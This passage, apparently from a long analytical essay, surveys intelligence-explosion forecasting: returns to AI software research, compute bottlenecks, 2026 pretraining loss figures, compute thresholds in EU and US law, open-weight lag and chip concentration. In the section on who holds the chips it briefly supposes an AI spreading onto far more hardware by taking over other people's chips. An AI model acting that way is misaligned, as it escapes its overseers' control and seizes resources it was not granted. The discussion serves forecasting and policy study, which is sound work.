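In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate $\sigma$ from how much computing and research labour OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Computing got much cheaper over that period while researchers' pay rose. The laboratories shifted strongly towards computing, as we would expect if the two are good substitutes. This first calculation gave 2.58, the figure in the example above.

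The second calculation counted experiments rather than operations, because a test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one. Whitfill and Wu divided each laboratory's research compute by the compute it used to train models, which gave the number of full-sized experiments it could run. Models had grown so quickly that the price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages, yet the laboratories had spent a growing share of their money on computing. That suggests they couldn't do without the experiments. This time $\sigma$ came out at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

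With the first value, a software intelligence explosion requires only $\lambda > \beta$, as before, but with the second it requires a negative $\beta$, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu found a negative $\beta$ fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

The data are too limited to distinguish between the two. There are 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of full-sized experiments constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took up about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs about 10%. An error in the ratio does not matter if it is the same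 factor every year, but Whitfill and Wu noted that a changing ratio could badly distort their second result.

The second calculation also weakens Eth and Davidson's answer about experiments needing less compute. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a full-sized experiment, but they also let the company train a more capable model with the same chips. If every experiment has to be as big as the largest model, the number of experiments stays the same. Researchers who could learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size could run a thousand times as many. An explosion with a fixed supply of chips might therefore depend on AI getting better at learning from small experiments.

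*The AI Futures Model*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in December 2025, gives a central role to *research taste*, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In the model, chips and coding labour limit how many experiments a company can run, and taste determines how much it learns from each. AI first automates coding and later acquires taste. Software efficiency still follows an equation like Jones's, but if taste improves quickly enough, progress on fixed chips can accelerate without more copies of the AI. Yudkowsky had likewise ranked better minds above more minds in 2013, and the model combines that view with limits set by the supply of chips.

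Evidence is mixed on how close AI was to having such taste. Anthropic compared its Claude models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, compared with half the time for models from 2025. But Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra (2026) studied four attempts by AI to do research autonomously and found weaknesses in both taste and execution.

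Cunningham and colleagues tried to judge whether AI's help with research was already enough to sustain an acceleration. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If $r$ for ordinary research is about 1, each doubling of efficiency has to double research effort to keep the pace from falling. That is roughly 15% more research productivity per point.

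From early 2025 to mid-2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. By the end of that period, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold increase in productivity over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues thought even fourfold was probably too high, but noted that each point had recently been adding more than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

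An acceleration could also stop quickly. Suppose training has two stages that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that stage's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before, and further progress would depend on people improving the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues expected such short accelerations because AI is better at improvements that are easy to check. They also thought AI might become much better at AI research without improving nearly as much at other work.

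### Gains that appear only at scale

All these estimates of $r$ come from years in which laboratories were also buying far more chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that this growth in chip purchases matters more than the models account for. They started from Ho's estimate that language-model algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the discoveries responsible.

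They first removed improvements from a small modern transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements saved less than tenfold, and less than the product of their separate savings. When rough estimates for improvements they couldn't test were added, the total for small models was still below 100-fold.

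Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains by comparing transformers with *LSTMs*, the leading kind of language network before 2017, at several sizes. The transformer's loss fell more steeply as compute grew. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, this trend gave the transformer a 352-fold advantage. Training on more text in proportion to model size, as Hoffmann's team had recommended, gave another 3.7-fold gain at that scale, and the other improvements gave about 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, the gains came to about 3,400-fold, less than a sixth of Ho's estimate. The transformer and the increase in training text made up 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

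So a laboratory that had kept using small training runs would have gained much less from the same discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20-fold over the whole period at 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law alone would have given in ten years.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Many recent transformers use a *mixture of experts*, which activates only part of the network for each token and roughly halves the compute needed. When a series of these models is trained with ever more compute, its efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays constant at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Anyone who puts the 63% figure into an equation for $r$ will predict continuing progress even if nobody discovers anything new.

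Cunningham and colleagues illustrated the consequence with an extreme case. Let ability $C$ depend on training compute $T$ and algorithms $A$ as

$$C = \min(A,\,T)\times T.$$

If $T$ is 100, improving $A$ from 10 to 100 makes the AI ten times as capable, but further improvement has no effect without more chips, so a software intelligence explosion would stop there. If real progress works even partly this way, estimates of $r$ from historical data are too high for a world with fixed compute.

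The evidence is limited because Gundlach and colleagues trained networks with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated their curves to runs roughly a million times as large. They didn't test methods introduced after 2023 or better training data, which some researchers consider the main source of recent progress. A laboratory with a big cluster would still get the full value of a new design at that cluster's size, but it couldn't count on the part of the historical rate of progress that came from moving to bigger clusters.

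### The loss figures of 2026

Outsiders had to guess at most of these quantities because AI companies had stopped publishing how they trained their models. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist broke with this practice in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gave the losses of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. The losses were measured after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models assigned to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

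Cotra, who had moved to METR since writing Bio Anchors, analysed the figures with colleagues there. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, getting from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, since each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute.

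One explanation is that AI had started to speed up AI research. Pachocki thought an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, was conceivable as soon as 2027. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggested instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, on chips it already had. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, supports part of this account, noting that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Averaged over the years since GPT-4, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is about 0.04 a year, roughly twice the slow rate rather than seven times.

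The measurements are also open to question. The same post mentions a suspicion that OpenAI hadn't corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens, and the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve was an artifact. The sample of code was also small. The fall in loss still holds despite these doubts, though the exact factor of seven deserves less confidence. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka took the fall as evidence that pretraining had not reached a plateau.

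Other measures of ability did not show the same break in early 2026. Progress on them had sped up earlier, around the time companies began using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach models to reason at length before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024, argued that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If each company sped up once, the reason could be that they adopted the same training method at different times, rather than that AI accelerated its own development.

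Pretraining loss can't measure this kind of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss. They scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, a difference that corresponds to about a thirtyfold increase in training compute by the conversion Cunningham and colleagues used. In December, METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output, which might explain why loss and capability follow different trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

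Yudkowsky said of the figures that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. He had raised the same objection with Ngo in 2021, and the new data extended the curve but did not resolve the objection.

Loss also doesn't show how much of an improvement came from algorithms. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan's team found for ordinary text in 2020, cutting the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly 40 times the compute if the method stayed the same. OpenAI could have achieved that reduction with larger training runs, better methods or both.

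In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), by now Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's loss curve and wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the most capable in the world, with less than 10²⁶ operations. GPT-3 took about 1/300 of that limit. If training compute had kept growing about fourfold a year after GPT-3, as it had been doing for notable models, it would have passed 10²⁷ operations by 2026.

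Kaplan added that outsiders had usually overestimated how much compute the models took. This affects estimates of $r$, because outsiders generally infer algorithmic progress by subtracting the expected contribution of extra compute from the growth in ability. If they assumed too much compute, they credited too little of the improvement to algorithms, and software efficiency grew faster than they thought. This correction works in the opposite direction from Gundlach's, and nobody outside the companies has the data to say which is larger.

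Kaplan, a lead author on the 2020 scaling laws paper, was now saying that algorithms had mattered more than scale. This partly vindicates Yudkowsky, but Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A laboratory may need little compute to train its final model because it used a great deal on the experiments that showed how. In that case, compute still drives progress, but much of its effect comes through better algorithms, and a count of the operations in the final run leaves out the compute used to find them.

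### An algorithm that needs little compute

Every model in this dispute treats better software as a multiplier on compute. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thought this left out the most important possibility. In *Foom and Doom*, a pair of essays from June 2025, he argued that language models aren't the kind of AI that will surpass people. He expected someone to eventually find a different, fairly simple learning algorithm, similar to the human brain's, that would need very little compute by the standards of current AI.

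His main evidence is the human brain. People invented language, science and technology without a larger intelligence to copy, and each person learns from far less material than a language model does. By the estimate behind Cotra's lifetime anchor, a brain does about 10²⁴ operations in thirty years, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ that Kaplan mentioned. If an algorithm could use chips about as well as the brain uses its cells, many organizations would already own enough hardware. This would be the hardware overhang of 2008 on a much larger scale.

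Byrnes also expected little warning. A language model learns by imitating people, so it can be useful long before it can work things out for itself. He argued that if an AI has to learn everything on its own, getting it to be useful at all would be only slightly easier than making it superhuman. He guessed that once this new kind of AI did anything impressive, superintelligence might take no more than thirty person-years of further research. The returns to software research hardly matter in this scenario, because people could finish the work before AI could help.

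Byrnes considered several replies. One was that somebody would already have found such a powerful algorithm if it existed. This is weak, since backpropagation and neural networks were around for decades before they worked well, and most of the field's money now goes into language models. Another was that language models would reach superintelligence first. A third was that language models would discover the new algorithm themselves, which would make it a late stage of the feedback loop that the compute models describe. The last two replies look stronger after 2026 than when he wrote, because AI had by then begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, although a proof is easier to check than a new design for AI.

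Christiano's 2018 argument also applies. The first version of a new algorithm is usually poor, so people might have time to see it improve. Byrnes's reason for expecting a sudden jump holds only if an AI that learns without imitation has little use while it is below human level. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely through self-play, is a mixed precedent. It went from random moves to superhuman play within days, but it did so in a single game with perfect feedback and used a great deal of compute.

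Gundlach's results also count somewhat against Byrnes. The transformer is the most important algorithmic change anyone has measured, but it looked like a modest improvement in small experiments. People learned how good it was by training big models. An algorithm as different as the one Byrnes has in mind might not follow that pattern, but if it did, the organizations with the most chips would be the first to notice how good it was.

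## What the compute framing made clearer

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI would either fizzle out or explode, since gradual progress would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. Once researchers measured software in units of compute, they could work out when his argument holds.

### Fizzle, explode or settle

If the number of chips is fixed and AI does all the research, Yudkowsky was right, because software then improves at a steady rate only if $r$, the returns to software research, is exactly 1. Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that economists call this kind of steady growth a "knife-edge".

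But AI companies keep buying chips. Let the compute that runs AI researchers grow at a steady rate $g$, and let $g_S$ be the growth rate of software efficiency. Ord treats the amount of AI labour as compute multiplied by software efficiency, so research effort grows at $g + g_S$. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues used, $r$ equals the growth of software divided by the growth of research effort whenever both are steady. Combining the two, which goes a step beyond both papers, gives

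$$r = \frac{g_S}{g + g_S}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g_S = \frac{r}{1-r}\,g.$$

For any $r$ between 0 and 1, software growth therefore settles at a steady rate. If software grows faster than this, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the supply of AI labour, and growth slows. If it grows more slowly, the extra chips speed it up. The table uses an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, and compares it with a doubling every four years.

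| $r$ | Growth rate of software | Doubling time of software if compute doubles every 7 months | If compute doubles every 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $g$ | 7 months | 4 years |
| 0.8 | $4g$ | 53 days | 1 year |
| 0.9 | $9g$ | 24 days | 5 months |

With $\lambda = 0.5$, once the gap between the current growth rate and the final one is small, it halves about every two doublings of compute, which takes 14 months at the current pace.

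Suppose that people can keep up as long as software efficiency doubles no more than once a month, and that a doubling time of over ten years counts as a fizzle. If compute doubles every seven months, the keyhole for gradual progress is any $r$ from about 0.06 to 0.88. If compute doubles every four years, it is about 0.29 to 0.98. The keyhole is a single point only if compute stops growing, so gradual progress doesn't need a coincidence while compute grows. It may still not happen, because most of the central estimates of $r$ from 2024 to 2026 were above 1, and only the one for chess programs, 0.83, was below 0.88.

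If $r$ is 1 or more, growth never settles at a steady rate. At exactly 1, growing compute makes the growth rate rise exponentially. Ord points out that such growth eventually exceeds every exponential but doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. Above 1, the equation reaches infinity in a finite time.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, worked through a case with $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. In that case, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before, even with a fixed number of chips. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast as at the start within about a year and a half.

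Real feedback loops can't speed up forever, because each round takes some time, which Ord calls the *generation time*. It matters for the same reason that the delayed neutrons mattered in Fermi's pile. If each round doubles software efficiency but never takes less than a month, efficiency can't grow more than 4,096-fold a year. Ord finds it plausible that growth would accelerate until it reached such a limit, continue at a steady and very fast rate, and finally level off. This would be an explosion by any ordinary standard, but it would include a period of the steady growth that Yudkowsky thought unlikely.

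The formula for $g_S$ assumes that AI does all the research and that there are enough chips for experiments. If chips for experiments are scarce, steady growth becomes more likely. With $\lambda/\beta = 1.2$, there is an explosion if research needs only thinking, but software growth settles at $3g$ if research depends equally on thinking and on chips for experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's extreme case, extra thinking can't substitute for experiments, so research effort grows only as fast as the supply of chips. Software growth then settles at $1.2g$, if experiments don't have to get bigger as models do.

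The other weak point is the assumption of a steady $g$, since better AI also brings in money to buy chips and can help design them. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, growth accelerates only if the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops add up to more than 1, so a software loop with a strength of 0.8 needs just over 0.2 from the rest of the economy. In a simple simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), AI does all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth goes to infinity within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that the software loop can sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%, compared with about 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Software progress may therefore stay steady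 only until AI has a large effect on the supply of chips.

### Translating the positions of 2008

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson used these quantities in 2008, but what they wrote suggests rough values.

| Quantity | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, $r$, once AI does the research | above 1 | about 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them | tenfold or less | up to 10⁸-fold |
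| Room for software to improve | about 10¹⁶-fold | several powers of ten for ems, then much less |

Yudkowsky's toy model of Intel is an extreme case. Each doubling takes the engineers the same amount of work as the last, so $\beta$ in Jones's equation is zero and $r$ is infinite.

Hanson expected the economy to end up doubling every week to every month. AI labour grows at $g/(1-r)$, the sum of the growth rates of compute and software. If the economy grew in step with AI labour and compute kept doubling every seven months, doubling every month would take an $r$ of about 0.86, and doubling every week would take about 0.97. Chip factories would presumably speed up too, and then a lower $r$ would be enough. Two forecasts that seemed to describe different kinds of world may therefore differ by only a few tenths in $r$, which is too small a difference for existing evidence to settle.

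The second row of the table draws on the argument about chimpanzees. If a modest change in architecture separates chimpanzees from humans, AI that can do a fifth of human work is probably close to AI that can do all of it. If ability instead depends on many separate skills and a lot of knowledge, as Hanson thought, the gap between the two could be very wide. If effective compute grows tenfold every two years, as Davidson estimates it would without AI's help, a tenfold gap takes two years to cross and a 10⁸-fold gap takes sixteen. This reasoning applies only to AI that people build step by step, since an em could do a person's whole job from the start.

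The last row expresses Yudkowsky's claim that a mind could run on a desktop computer in terms of compute. A desktop from 2008 did perhaps 5 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ in thirty years. If a well-designed mind could learn everything it needs on that machine in thirty years, it would take about 10¹⁶ times less compute than Davidson's best guess of 10³⁶ FLOP for training with 2020 methods. Yudkowsky's claim, one of the most extravagant of 2008, is near the edge of the range that Davidson and Houlden used, though their range has a later starting point.

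The dispute between architecture and content can't be restated in terms of compute, because a better network design and better training text both count as software efficiency if they reduce the compute needed for a given result. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress might come from better data. If so, the growth of software efficiency, which looks like evidence for Yudkowsky, is largely growth in what Hanson called content. The probabilities that Hanson and Yudkowsky gave in 2008 can't be restated in terms of compute either. They were about a single system becoming overwhelmingly powerful, and a model with one leading training run and no rivals can't produce such a probability.

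It is now easier to find the source of a disagreement on questions that the models cover. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion never occurs when the rate of efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of its range, and occurs 85% of the time when it is in the fastest fifth. Two people who disagree only about this rate can therefore disagree completely about an explosion, and they know that measuring the rate would help. Forecasters can also predict the same quantity. In an August 2025 study by METR, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

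### Guesses behind the decimals

This precision can also mislead, as a reader of Davidson and Houlden complained. In the steady-growth formula, raising $r$ from 0.8 to 0.9 more than doubles the speed of software progress, and at 1 there is no steady rate. Yet for one of the three fields that Chan and colleagues averaged, the 90% interval for $r$ runs from 0.38 to 2.71, so the exact answer the formula gives for the middle of that interval means very little.

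A less obvious assumption is also that the equation still applies during an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year, which is far slower. The apparent pace of progress also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks linear in rating points but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Software efficiency has a natural scale because it is measured in operations, but it may still not be the right measure of intelligence.

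This criticism is fair, but Yudkowsky's judgment about the keyhole also depended on a guess about returns. With an equation, readers can change the guess and see how much the conclusion changes.

### Partial automation as a stage

In 2008, most of the argument, apart from Hanson's economic models, was about the world before and after AI could do everything. Davidson focused on measuring the period of partial automation in between, and by 2026 there were figures to compare with those from his model.

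Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% over about half a year, ending in August 2026. If 26% at one company corresponds roughly to the start of Davidson's stage for AI research, his 2023 estimates imply about five more years to full automation, with a 10% chance of less than one year and a 10% chance of more than 25. The comparison is loose because Davidson's stage is defined by what AI could readily do, rather than what it was already doing. Chan and colleagues expected faster progress, projecting from METR's recent trend that AI would complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028.

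The speed-up during this stage is very uneven. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do a fraction $\alpha$ of research tasks and there is unlimited AI labour, research can be at most

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

times as productive as before. Here $\sigma$ measures how well work on one task can replace work on another, and Tadepalli set it at 0.61. The limit is about 2.2 times when AI can do 26% of the tasks, 6 times at half and 370 times at 90%. By this reckoning, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 was too high, unless AI also made them much faster at the tasks they still led. Most of the acceleration comes late in the stage, so a small effect early on is weak evidence that the later effect will be small.

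In this model, the share of tasks that need people never reaches zero, but an explosion can still happen if that share shrinks fast enough. Most earlier models of a software explosion started from the point when AI could do all the research.

Compute can also be used to estimate how many AI workers there would be at the end of the stage. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and they allow for a tenfold error either way. This assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than the AI of 2026.

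### Compute in law

Lawmakers can limit the number of operations in a training run, which they can't do for insight. A company can estimate that number before the run starts, and an inspector can check the estimate against the number of chips and the running time. If each chip does about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 chips takes nearly a year.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Their developers must publish information about new models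 and report critical safety incidents, and those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but doesn't take effect until January 2027.

The main objection to any fixed threshold is that better algorithms let equally capable models fall below it. If software efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now will take 10²⁵ in about two years, or in one year if efficiency grows tenfold annually. If the law counts operations as Kaplan did, most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some of the world's most capable, were already below California's threshold.

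Defenders reply that a threshold is only a first filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny, but shouldn't use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. Such a filter spares small developers, and regulators can adjust it. The European Commission can change its threshold or designate a model below it, and a California agency must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027.

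The reply works well if the aim is to find the most capable models at any given time, since the companies with the most chips can use the new algorithms too. It works less well if the aim is to guard against a particular danger, such as help with making a weapon. If efficiency triples each year, regulators would have to lower a threshold of 10²⁶ to about 4 × 10²⁴ after three years to keep covering models with the same ability, and the lower threshold would apply to many more developers.

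A threshold on training runs would also be a poor way to detect a software intelligence explosion, which needs no new chips. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, which would help outsiders estimate $r$. They also suggest that the strictest rules could depend on how good a company's AI is at AI research. Ord proposes that the leading laboratories report their generation times, because a company that cut the time between models from six months to one could speed up the loop without training a model above the threshold.

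## The questions of 2008 that the models leave out

If laboratories reported their generation times, regulators would know how fast the leader was moving, but not how soon anyone else could catch up. Most takeoff models can't be used to estimate that either, because they represent only one leading developer or treat the whole industry as a single unit. Whether others could keep up was the main point in dispute in 2008. Yudkowsky expected one project to pull far ahead of the rest of the world, while Hanson expected its improvements to leak to others.

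### How far behind the others are

Open-weight models give a rough idea of how quickly abilities spread, because anyone can download their *weights*, the connection strengths learned in training. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available proprietary model first matched the scores of the best open ones. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

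The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions, possibly because developers of open models are better at preparing for tests they can see. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which are the models that matter in a takeoff.

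What a lag is worth depends on how fast the leader is improving. Suppose a follower repeats the leader's progress $L$ days later, and the leader's software efficiency doubles every $d$ days. The leader's software is then

$$2^{L/d}$$

times as efficient as the follower's. With a lag of 93 days, that is about 1.4 times if software doubles every seven months and 15 times if it doubles every 24 days. Those are the steady rates for an $r$ of 0.5 and 0.9 if compute keeps doubling every seven months. If $r$ is above 1, the ratio keeps growing until software nears its limits, even though the follower is never more than 93 days behind. So $r$ affects how local a takeoff would be as well as how fast.

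The lag could change, though. Yudkowsky expected AI systems to have trouble using what other systems had learned, because each would have its own architecture. According to 1a3orn's *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Hanson was clearly right about this. Nearly everyone adopted the transformer, so an improvement to it can help with speech, text and images. People can also combine two image generators by averaging their weights, if both started from the same model. This shows that transfer is technically easy, but companies can still keep their improvements secret.

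Followers can also learn from a leader's products by *distillation*, training a model on another model's answers. Some critics attribute most of the progress of Chinese open models to it. The columnist 佘 (2026) disagrees in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, noting that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. Moonshot credits the earlier Kimi K3 to its own changes in architecture. A company can use distillation and also improve its architecture, so this evidence doesn't settle how much each contributed. The answer matters for a takeoff because a leader that stopped selling access to its best model would cut off distillation but not independent invention.

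Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considered whether the country that leads in AI could dominate the world through economic growth alone. One commenter on the essay thought that leaks would nearly stop once AIs did the research, because no human employees would know the secrets and no human spy could join a company staffed by AIs. The commenter thought that even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a lead of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

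This is a good objection to Hanson's historical argument, since in all his cases the knowledge was in people's heads. But a thief who copies a model's weights gets everything it has learned at once, which was never possible with a factory or a laboratory. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, includes both possibilities. Rival companies start out three to nine months behind a fictional American leader, and China later steals the leader's weights.

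### Who has the chips

Compute was less concentrated among laboratories than a story about a single winner would suggest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent:

| Laboratory | H100 equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
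| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
| Meta | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.6 to 0.7 million |

The AI in "Hard Takeoff" spreads onto five thousand times as much hardware. To do the same, OpenAI's models would have needed almost nine billion H100s, about 1,400 times as many as all five laboratories were using. Epoch AI thinks the leading laboratories probably don't have most of the world's AI compute, so one of their models could still spread onto several times as much hardware by taking over other people's chips. But companies that build AI with enormous amounts of hardware have already used up much of the overhang. The overhang would return if somebody found an algorithm that needed far less compute, as Byrnes expects.

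Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so to expand quickly they would need the cooperation of the companies they rent from, some of which are also competitors.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) argues that the distribution of power depends on which feedback loop drives the explosion. If better software is enough, the owners of AI chips and algorithms would hold most of the power, and the explosion would probably start in the United States. If AI also has to design better chips, countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share that power. If robots have to build more chip factories, China and the Gulf states might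 play a large part. Researchers are still studying locality, but mostly through scenarios and separate essays, because the growth models contain only one developer.

### Jumps in other technologies

Hanson thought a single team could get far ahead only if progress was *lumpy*, meaning that a few discoveries accounted for most of it. In the compute models, software efficiency usually rises smoothly. Davidson allowed for jumps only as a separate adjustment.

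The best evidence on how often jumps happen comes from other technologies. For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which grew until 2020, researchers collected 38 trends, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the height of the tallest building. They measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record goes from $y_0$ to $y_1$ after $t$ years, and the earlier trend was a steady $g$ units a year, the size of the jump is

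$$\frac{y_1-y_0}{g}-t.$$

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. Reaching 800 at that rate would have taken 100 years, so a new record of 800 today is a jump of 95 years.

AI Impacts found ten events that clearly produced a jump of more than a century's progress in at least one trend. Nuclear weapons brought roughly 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit of weight, and the first non-stop transatlantic flight brought roughly 350 years of progress in how fast an army could send a bomb that far. Twelve of the 38 trends clearly contained a jump this large. The researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so they treated their results as a loose upper limit. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, suggested that about four technologies in 50 would have such a jump, and that even this might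 be an overestimate.

The type of measure also mattered a lot:

| What the trend measures | Trends | With a jump of over 10 years | With a jump of over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A basic physical quantity, such as the brightness of a light | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its job | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Nuclear weapons, for example, brought a huge jump in energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. If AI resembles these cases, its score on some technical measure could jump while its usefulness rises more gradually. That would support Christiano's view, although six trends are a small sample.

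The two AI trends in the survey were fairly smooth. Chess programs' ratings never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet's contest result wasn't a jump of that size either, although it could be compared with only two earlier years of results. AlexNet mattered largely because people then put far more money and hardware into neural networks.

Some discoveries changed the rate of progress as well as the record. After the discovery of a new superconductor in 1987, the highest temperature at which any material superconducts rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4. After the printing press arrived, the number of books produced in western Europe doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. Such discoveries are closer to what Yudkowsky meant by an insight. A takeoff model with a fixed $r$ leaves them out, because they would change $r$.

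On average, the trends had about one large, clear jump per thousand years. At that rate, the chance of one during a three-year takeoff is 0.3%. But if jumps depend on the amount of research rather than the number of years, and AI fits a century of research into those three years, the chance is about 10%. The survey can't show which way of counting is better.

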